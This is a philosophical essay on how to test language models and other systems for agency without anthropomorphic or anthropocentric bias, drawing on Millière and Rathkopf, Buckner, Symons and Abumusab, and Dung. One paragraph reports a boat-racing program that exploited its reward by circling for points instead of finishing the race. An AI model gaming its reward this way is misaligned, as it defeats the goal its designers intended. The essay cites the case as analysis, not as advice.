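People who agree on what agency requires can still test for it unfairly. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two biases. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to language models without justification. Anthropocentric bias is judging models by human standards without justification and refusing to recognise abilities that differ from ours.

Millière and Rathkopf also distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is nervous, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models infer incompetence from failure but don't infer competence from success. This is too sweeping, since Michal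 Kosinski took GPT-4's success on false-belief problems as a possible sign of real ability. But inferring incompetence from failure can certainly be wrong.

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man by the cupboards holds are rusty". The verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come in between. People did better than the models, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been given. A few examples could hardly have taught the models English grammar, so they probably already had the ability they had seemed to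 lack in the first test.

A model may also fail because it is allowed too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needs larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With only a few rounds of internal processing, the model was more likely to fill the blank with "jars". With more rounds, it was more likely to choose the correct answer, "glow sticks". Something similar could happen in a test of goal-directed control. A model that has to name a lever in one word might choose the one that yields worthless food, but choose the one that yields water if it could first write out what each lever does.

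Sometimes a network has a good method but another process interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition, while answers it had memorised earlier still spoiled its results. Similarly, an adult who knows where her new office is may turn towards the old one because her habit is quicker, and nobody concludes that she is unable to choose a route.

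People routinely make such allowances for infants. The youngest children in Ben Kenward's study, for example, may not have learned what the button did. If a language-model agent keeps using a command that no longer works, an investigator should likewise check whether the agent could have detected the change. But an investigator who can always blame the conditions will never find a machine incompetent. Anyone who blames the conditions should therefore also predict that performance will improve once the obstacle is removed, as it did in Lampinen's test.

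Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different process from ours. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add 36 and 59 the way schools teach. Millière and Rathkopf think a method's success across a wide range of cases matters, not whether people use it.

### The idealised human

Tests can also be unfair because investigators overestimate people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this mistake "anthropofabulation". It combines a definition based on humans with an exaggerated idea of how well humans meet it.

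Research on animals has faced the same problem. In some comparisons of children and chimpanzees, the children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced a stranger through a plastic screen. Buckner suggests that researchers overlooked such differences because they assumed human performance couldn't depend on comfortable surroundings.

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2018 that deep neural networks don't really learn. They held that someone has really learned something only if she can demonstrate it from formal definitions, like a student who proves a theorem. Buckner points out that, by this standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk.

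Buckner argues that it is misleading to count a toy as one example when comparing an infant who learns from it with a machine that needs thousands of examples to learn the same thing. Human vision takes in roughly ten images per second, so ten minutes with a toy provides about 6,000 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner estimates that the total could fairly come to tens of thousands. The estimate is rough because nobody knows exactly how to count examples for a brain, but the number is plainly greater than one.

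His example about rewards is closer to the question of agency. A program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Exploiting a badly chosen reward doesn't show that a system isn't an agent, because people do it too. Some players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earns them a little experience. We conclude that the designers made a mistake and that the players were clever to find it. The comparison doesn't establish that the boat program is an agent, though, since a player can also get bored and decide to do something else.

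Buckner acknowledges most of the limits of his argument. He leaves language out of his comparison, accepts human-centred definitions for traits that really are unique to humans, and allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. For example, an airline might require software to explain its decisions better than a pilot can, because one fault could affect a thousand aircraft at once. That would be a standard for using the software, not for deciding whether it acts. When people fall short of a criterion of agency, that is evidence against the criterion, but it is not evidence that a machine is an agent. If a criterion requires perfect knowledge of one's own reasons, the fact that people misreport theirs shows only that the criterion is too strict.

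### Which error is likelier

People can also apply a standard equally by describing humans in such minimal terms that a machine fits the description. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they string words together by probability without understanding them. In December 2022 Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Symons and Abumusab object that denying that human action is special avoids the question of whether machines act. They think philosophers who dismiss the idea of an artificial agent as a simple confusion make the opposite mistake.

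In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) write that anthropomorphism is automatic and occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. A researcher may write that a model "thinks" only because it is shorter than the alternative, so the frequency of these terms is a better measure of how researchers write than of what they believe.

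Ibrahim and Cheng question the assumption that researchers should evaluate models on tests made for humans. This assumption can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model. If a model passes a bar exam, people may assume it can do everything a human who passed could do. If it then miscounts the letters in a word, they may decide that it never understood anything, because a human who couldn't count letters wouldn't have passed.

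No one can count how often each error occurs, because there is no agreed list of which machines are agents, but the available evidence suggests when each is more likely. The experiments on perceived agency mostly show people responding too readily to movement, speech and prompt replies. In the examples of the opposite error, researchers underrated a model's narrow skills, such as grammar, because it had failed a test. So anthropomorphism is the likelier mistake when someone is impressed by a chat model's conversation and concludes that it acts on its own reasons. Anthropocentric bias is the greater danger when a machine fails a test made for people or has no voice or face to attract attention.

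A sceptic who discounts everything a machine does will avoid being fooled by a friendly chatbot, but she will also dismiss the results of a careful experiment on the network inside it. For this reason, Millière and Rathkopf say that countering one bias with the opposite one won't make anyone impartial.

### Who else a strict criterion excludes

Symons and Abumusab criticise what they call threshold accounts, which set a single sharp standard for agency based on adult human psychology. They argue that a young child who grabs a toy from someone because she wants to play with it acts intentionally, even if she can't understand the consequences or appreciate why she shouldn't. They say the same of chimpanzees and of people whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from meeting a demanding standard of rationality. Wong likewise calls it chauvinistic to treat the conditions on healthy adult human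 agency as conditions on all agency.

One can test any criterion for agency by making it strict enough to exclude a language-model agent that works for hours, then checking which humans it also excludes. The table does this for six requirements. Sceptics would say that a language-model agent fails all six, though for the two that mention consciousness they are assuming that the agent isn't conscious.

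| Requirement | Infant | Person with locked-in syndrome | Adult driving from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps itself going without help from others | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| Can question and revise its own goals | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |
| Produces and maintains itself | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Deliberates consciously about each choice | Fails | Sometimes meets it | Fails |
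| Reliably gives its real reasons | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Is conscious | Very probably meets it | Meets it | Meets it |

**Autonomy.** After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He wrote a book by having an assistant recite the alphabet and blinking at the letter he wanted. He needed constant care, yet hardly anyone would deny that he wrote the book. In Dung's terms, he had little efficacy, less than a language-model agent that edits files directly. Even a chat model doesn't obviously have less than he did, since his output was also text that other people had to act on. More importantly, Bauby composed passages in his head before the assistant arrived, whereas a chat model does nothing until it gets a prompt.

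Dependence on other people is therefore a bad reason to deny that a machine is an agent. Requiring the ability to revise one's goals would count Bauby as an agent, but it would exclude infants.

**Decision-making.** Requiring conscious deliberation about each choice rules out infants and most of what a driver does on her way to work. A defender of this criterion can require only the ability to deliberate, which the driver has even when she isn't using it. Infants still fail, but it is less clear that a language-model agent does, because it can write out its options, compare them and change its plan. If someone denies that this is real deliberation because nothing conscious is going on, then their criterion is consciousness, and the requirement of deliberation adds nothing.

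**Intentional action.** This criterion depends on what counts as a belief. Dung warns against assuming that a state must be exactly like a human belief to count as one, and adopts a definition by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On their view, a belief is a state that carries information, has some internal structure, changes in response to new evidence and can combine with different desires. For instance, if the driver learns that a bridge has closed, she can change her route whether she wants to get to work or to the beach. Chimpanzees and some machines could have beliefs in this sense.

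Dung adds that a belief may be a system's own reason only if the system can reflect on it and approve or reject it. Infants can't do this. They are still agents on Dung's account, but they wouldn't be on the standard conception.

A defender of the standard conception can accept that infants aren't agents, as Davidson accepted that they have no beliefs. This position is consistent, but the defender must then say that an infant's reaching for a toy is either something that merely happens to the infant or some third thing between acting and being acted on. If there is a third category, machines might belong in it too, and the interesting question would be what qualifies something for it.

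Only two requirements in the table, self-maintenance and consciousness, exclude the machine without excluding any of the three people. Neither depends on how a system selects what to do. A sceptic who relies on them passes the equal-standards test, but she has to accept that self-maintenance makes a bacterium an agent. She also has to accept that consciousness is very hard to check in anything that can't tell us about it, and not much easier to check in a machine that can.

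Weakening the criteria is also not a simple solution. Symons and Abumusab conclude that chatbots are agents in a minimal, social sense because a chatbot is distinct from the person it talks to, influences the conversation, and follows rules, such as the 23 that the chatbot Sparrow had for conversing ethically. They treat following these rules as enough to meet Barandiaran and colleagues' condition about norms. On this reading, as on Longin's, a thermostat meets the condition too. An employee who follows a script also gets her rules from someone else, but following them isn't what makes her an agent.

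### Humans as the paradigm

One defence of a human standard is that we learn what "acting" means from the example of healthy adults. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees, hears or is conscious. On this view, the word "agent" would have no definite meaning without a comparison with people, so comparing machines with people isn't a bias.

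Healthy adults are clear cases of agents, so any criterion for agency has to include them. Judgements about them can therefore refute a criterion in a way that judgements about machines can't, at least for now. This asymmetry affects how we choose a criterion, but we can still apply the chosen criterion equally to humans and machines.

However, the reply leaves open which features of the examples matter. Birds were once the standard examples of things that fly under their own power, but it would have been a mistake to infer from them that flying requires flapping, since aeroplanes fly without it. Other differences do matter. A model bird thrown across a room has the same shape as a real one but isn't flying under its own power.

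Millière and Rathkopf respond to a similar objection by borrowing the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea that human abilities can guide the start of an investigation without setting conditions that everything else has to meet. An investigator might begin with how people plan, look for something similar in a machine, and revise her description of planning based on what she finds. She needs some limit on these revisions, such as keeping the verdict about healthy adults fixed, or anything she found could count as planning.

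### Growing into reason

Another reply is that infants could be agents even if they fail a strict criterion, because they belong to a kind of creature that normally develops reason, while a language-model agent doesn't. Anscombe remarked in 1958 that human beings have a certain number of teeth, meaning the number for the species rather than the average number people actually have. Similarly, one might say that human beings act for reasons, and that this is true of infants as members of the species, although they can't do so yet.

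However, agency is a capacity to act, and belonging to a kind doesn't give an individual that capacity. Infants belong to a kind that walks, but a newborn can't walk. An infant reaching for a toy seems to be doing something now. If it died the next day and never developed reason, we would still say it had reached for the toy.

The reply also fails for animals. Cats never develop reason, so a cat can't meet the strict criterion either as an individual or through its kind. Yet a cat stalking a bird is surely acting. If cats can act without belonging to a kind that develops reason, infants don't need to belong to one to act either.

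Kind membership is more plausible as a basis for how we should treat someone than as a criterion for agency. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* discusses the philosopher Cora Diamond's view that our sense of one another as fellow human beings comes before any moral principle based on shared capacities. On that view, we don't check what a baby can do before deciding whether to care about it. This could be a good reason to protect infants and not programs, but it would apply even if infants weren't agents, so it doesn't help to decide whether something is an agent.

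### Evidence from systems trained on human text

A third reply accepts that the same standards should apply to humans and machines, but denies that the same behaviour is equally good evidence in both cases. Language models learned from text in which people describe their plans, give reasons and apologise, so they may produce the signs of a capacity without having it. Jonathan Birch, writing about sentience, calls this difficulty the gaming problem.

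Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | can plan) / P(pass | can't plan)

Suppose an ape and a language model each pass a test of planning. Before the test, an investigator assigns each a 0.1 probability of being able to plan. Either would pass with probability 0.9 if it could plan. An ape that can't plan would pass only by luck, with probability 0.01, but a model that can't plan would pass with probability 0.6 because its training text contains so many descriptions of plans.

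For the ape, the odds become 1/9 × 0.9/0.01 = 10, a probability of about 0.91. For the model, they become 1/9 × 0.9/0.6 = 1/6, a probability of about 0.14. These invented numbers illustrate how an investigator can apply the same rule to both and reach very different conclusions.

This reply succeeds against anyone who infers agency from a chatbot's conversation. It doesn't conflict with the argument for equal application, because that argument concerns systems that are alike in F, and behaviour is usually only evidence of F. The reply sometimes applies to people too. A two-year-old who says "sorry" may only be copying her parents, so her apology is weak evidence of regret.

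How much the reply matters depends on the test. An investigator can invent a setting that no text describes, change what an action leads to there, and see whether the model's choice changes. She can also alter the activity inside the network, as Jack Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with that of California. A model that can't plan should be much less likely to pass these tests. If its probability of passing fell from 0.6 to 0.01, a pass would be as strong evidence of planning as the ape's result.

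Training on human text can make a model's failures less informative, as well as its successes. A model may miss an easy question because unusual wording leads it towards a familiar answer, even though it can solve the same problem in another form. Someone who discounts a model's successes because of its training should discount some of its failures for the same reason.

### Two concepts

Perhaps people and machines need different concepts of agency. Chemists discovered in the nineteenth century that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different compositions. Human and machine agency might also look alike but be different things. A person who pursues a goal for hours usually gets tired, cares how things turn out and can be ashamed of failing. If the two kinds of agency are different, pursuing a goal for hours would not show that a language-model agent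 also has these traits.

Millière and Rathkopf are open to this possibility. They think research on language models may eventually lead to new categories for describing what these systems do well and badly, instead of categories based on people. Facal reports that Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre made a related point at the IVADO symposium, observing that discussions of human agency often focus on autonomy and self-determination, while discussions of AI agency tend to focus on alignment, control and governance.

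Some disputes would disappear if we had separate concepts of action for humans and machines. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and no discovery about submarines would prove the speakers wrong. If "act" were like "swim", saying that machines don't act would only describe how English speakers use the word. It would be a poor reason to think that a machine can't pursue a harmful goal, just as the fact that we don't say submarines swim is a poor reason to think they can't cross an ocean.

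Having separate concepts of agency for people and machines is also inconvenient when a person and a machine do something together. Symons and Abumusab describe a car's anti-lock braking system, which rapidly releases and reapplies the brakes when a wheel is about to lock. The driver presses the pedal, but the system makes adjustments too fast for her to be aware of. They argue that she can't be morally responsible for those adjustments. After a crash, an investigator working out what she is responsible for has to compare what she controlled with what the system controlled, and needs a word like "control" that means the same thing for both. The investigator could still keep a separate word for agents that can feel remorse.
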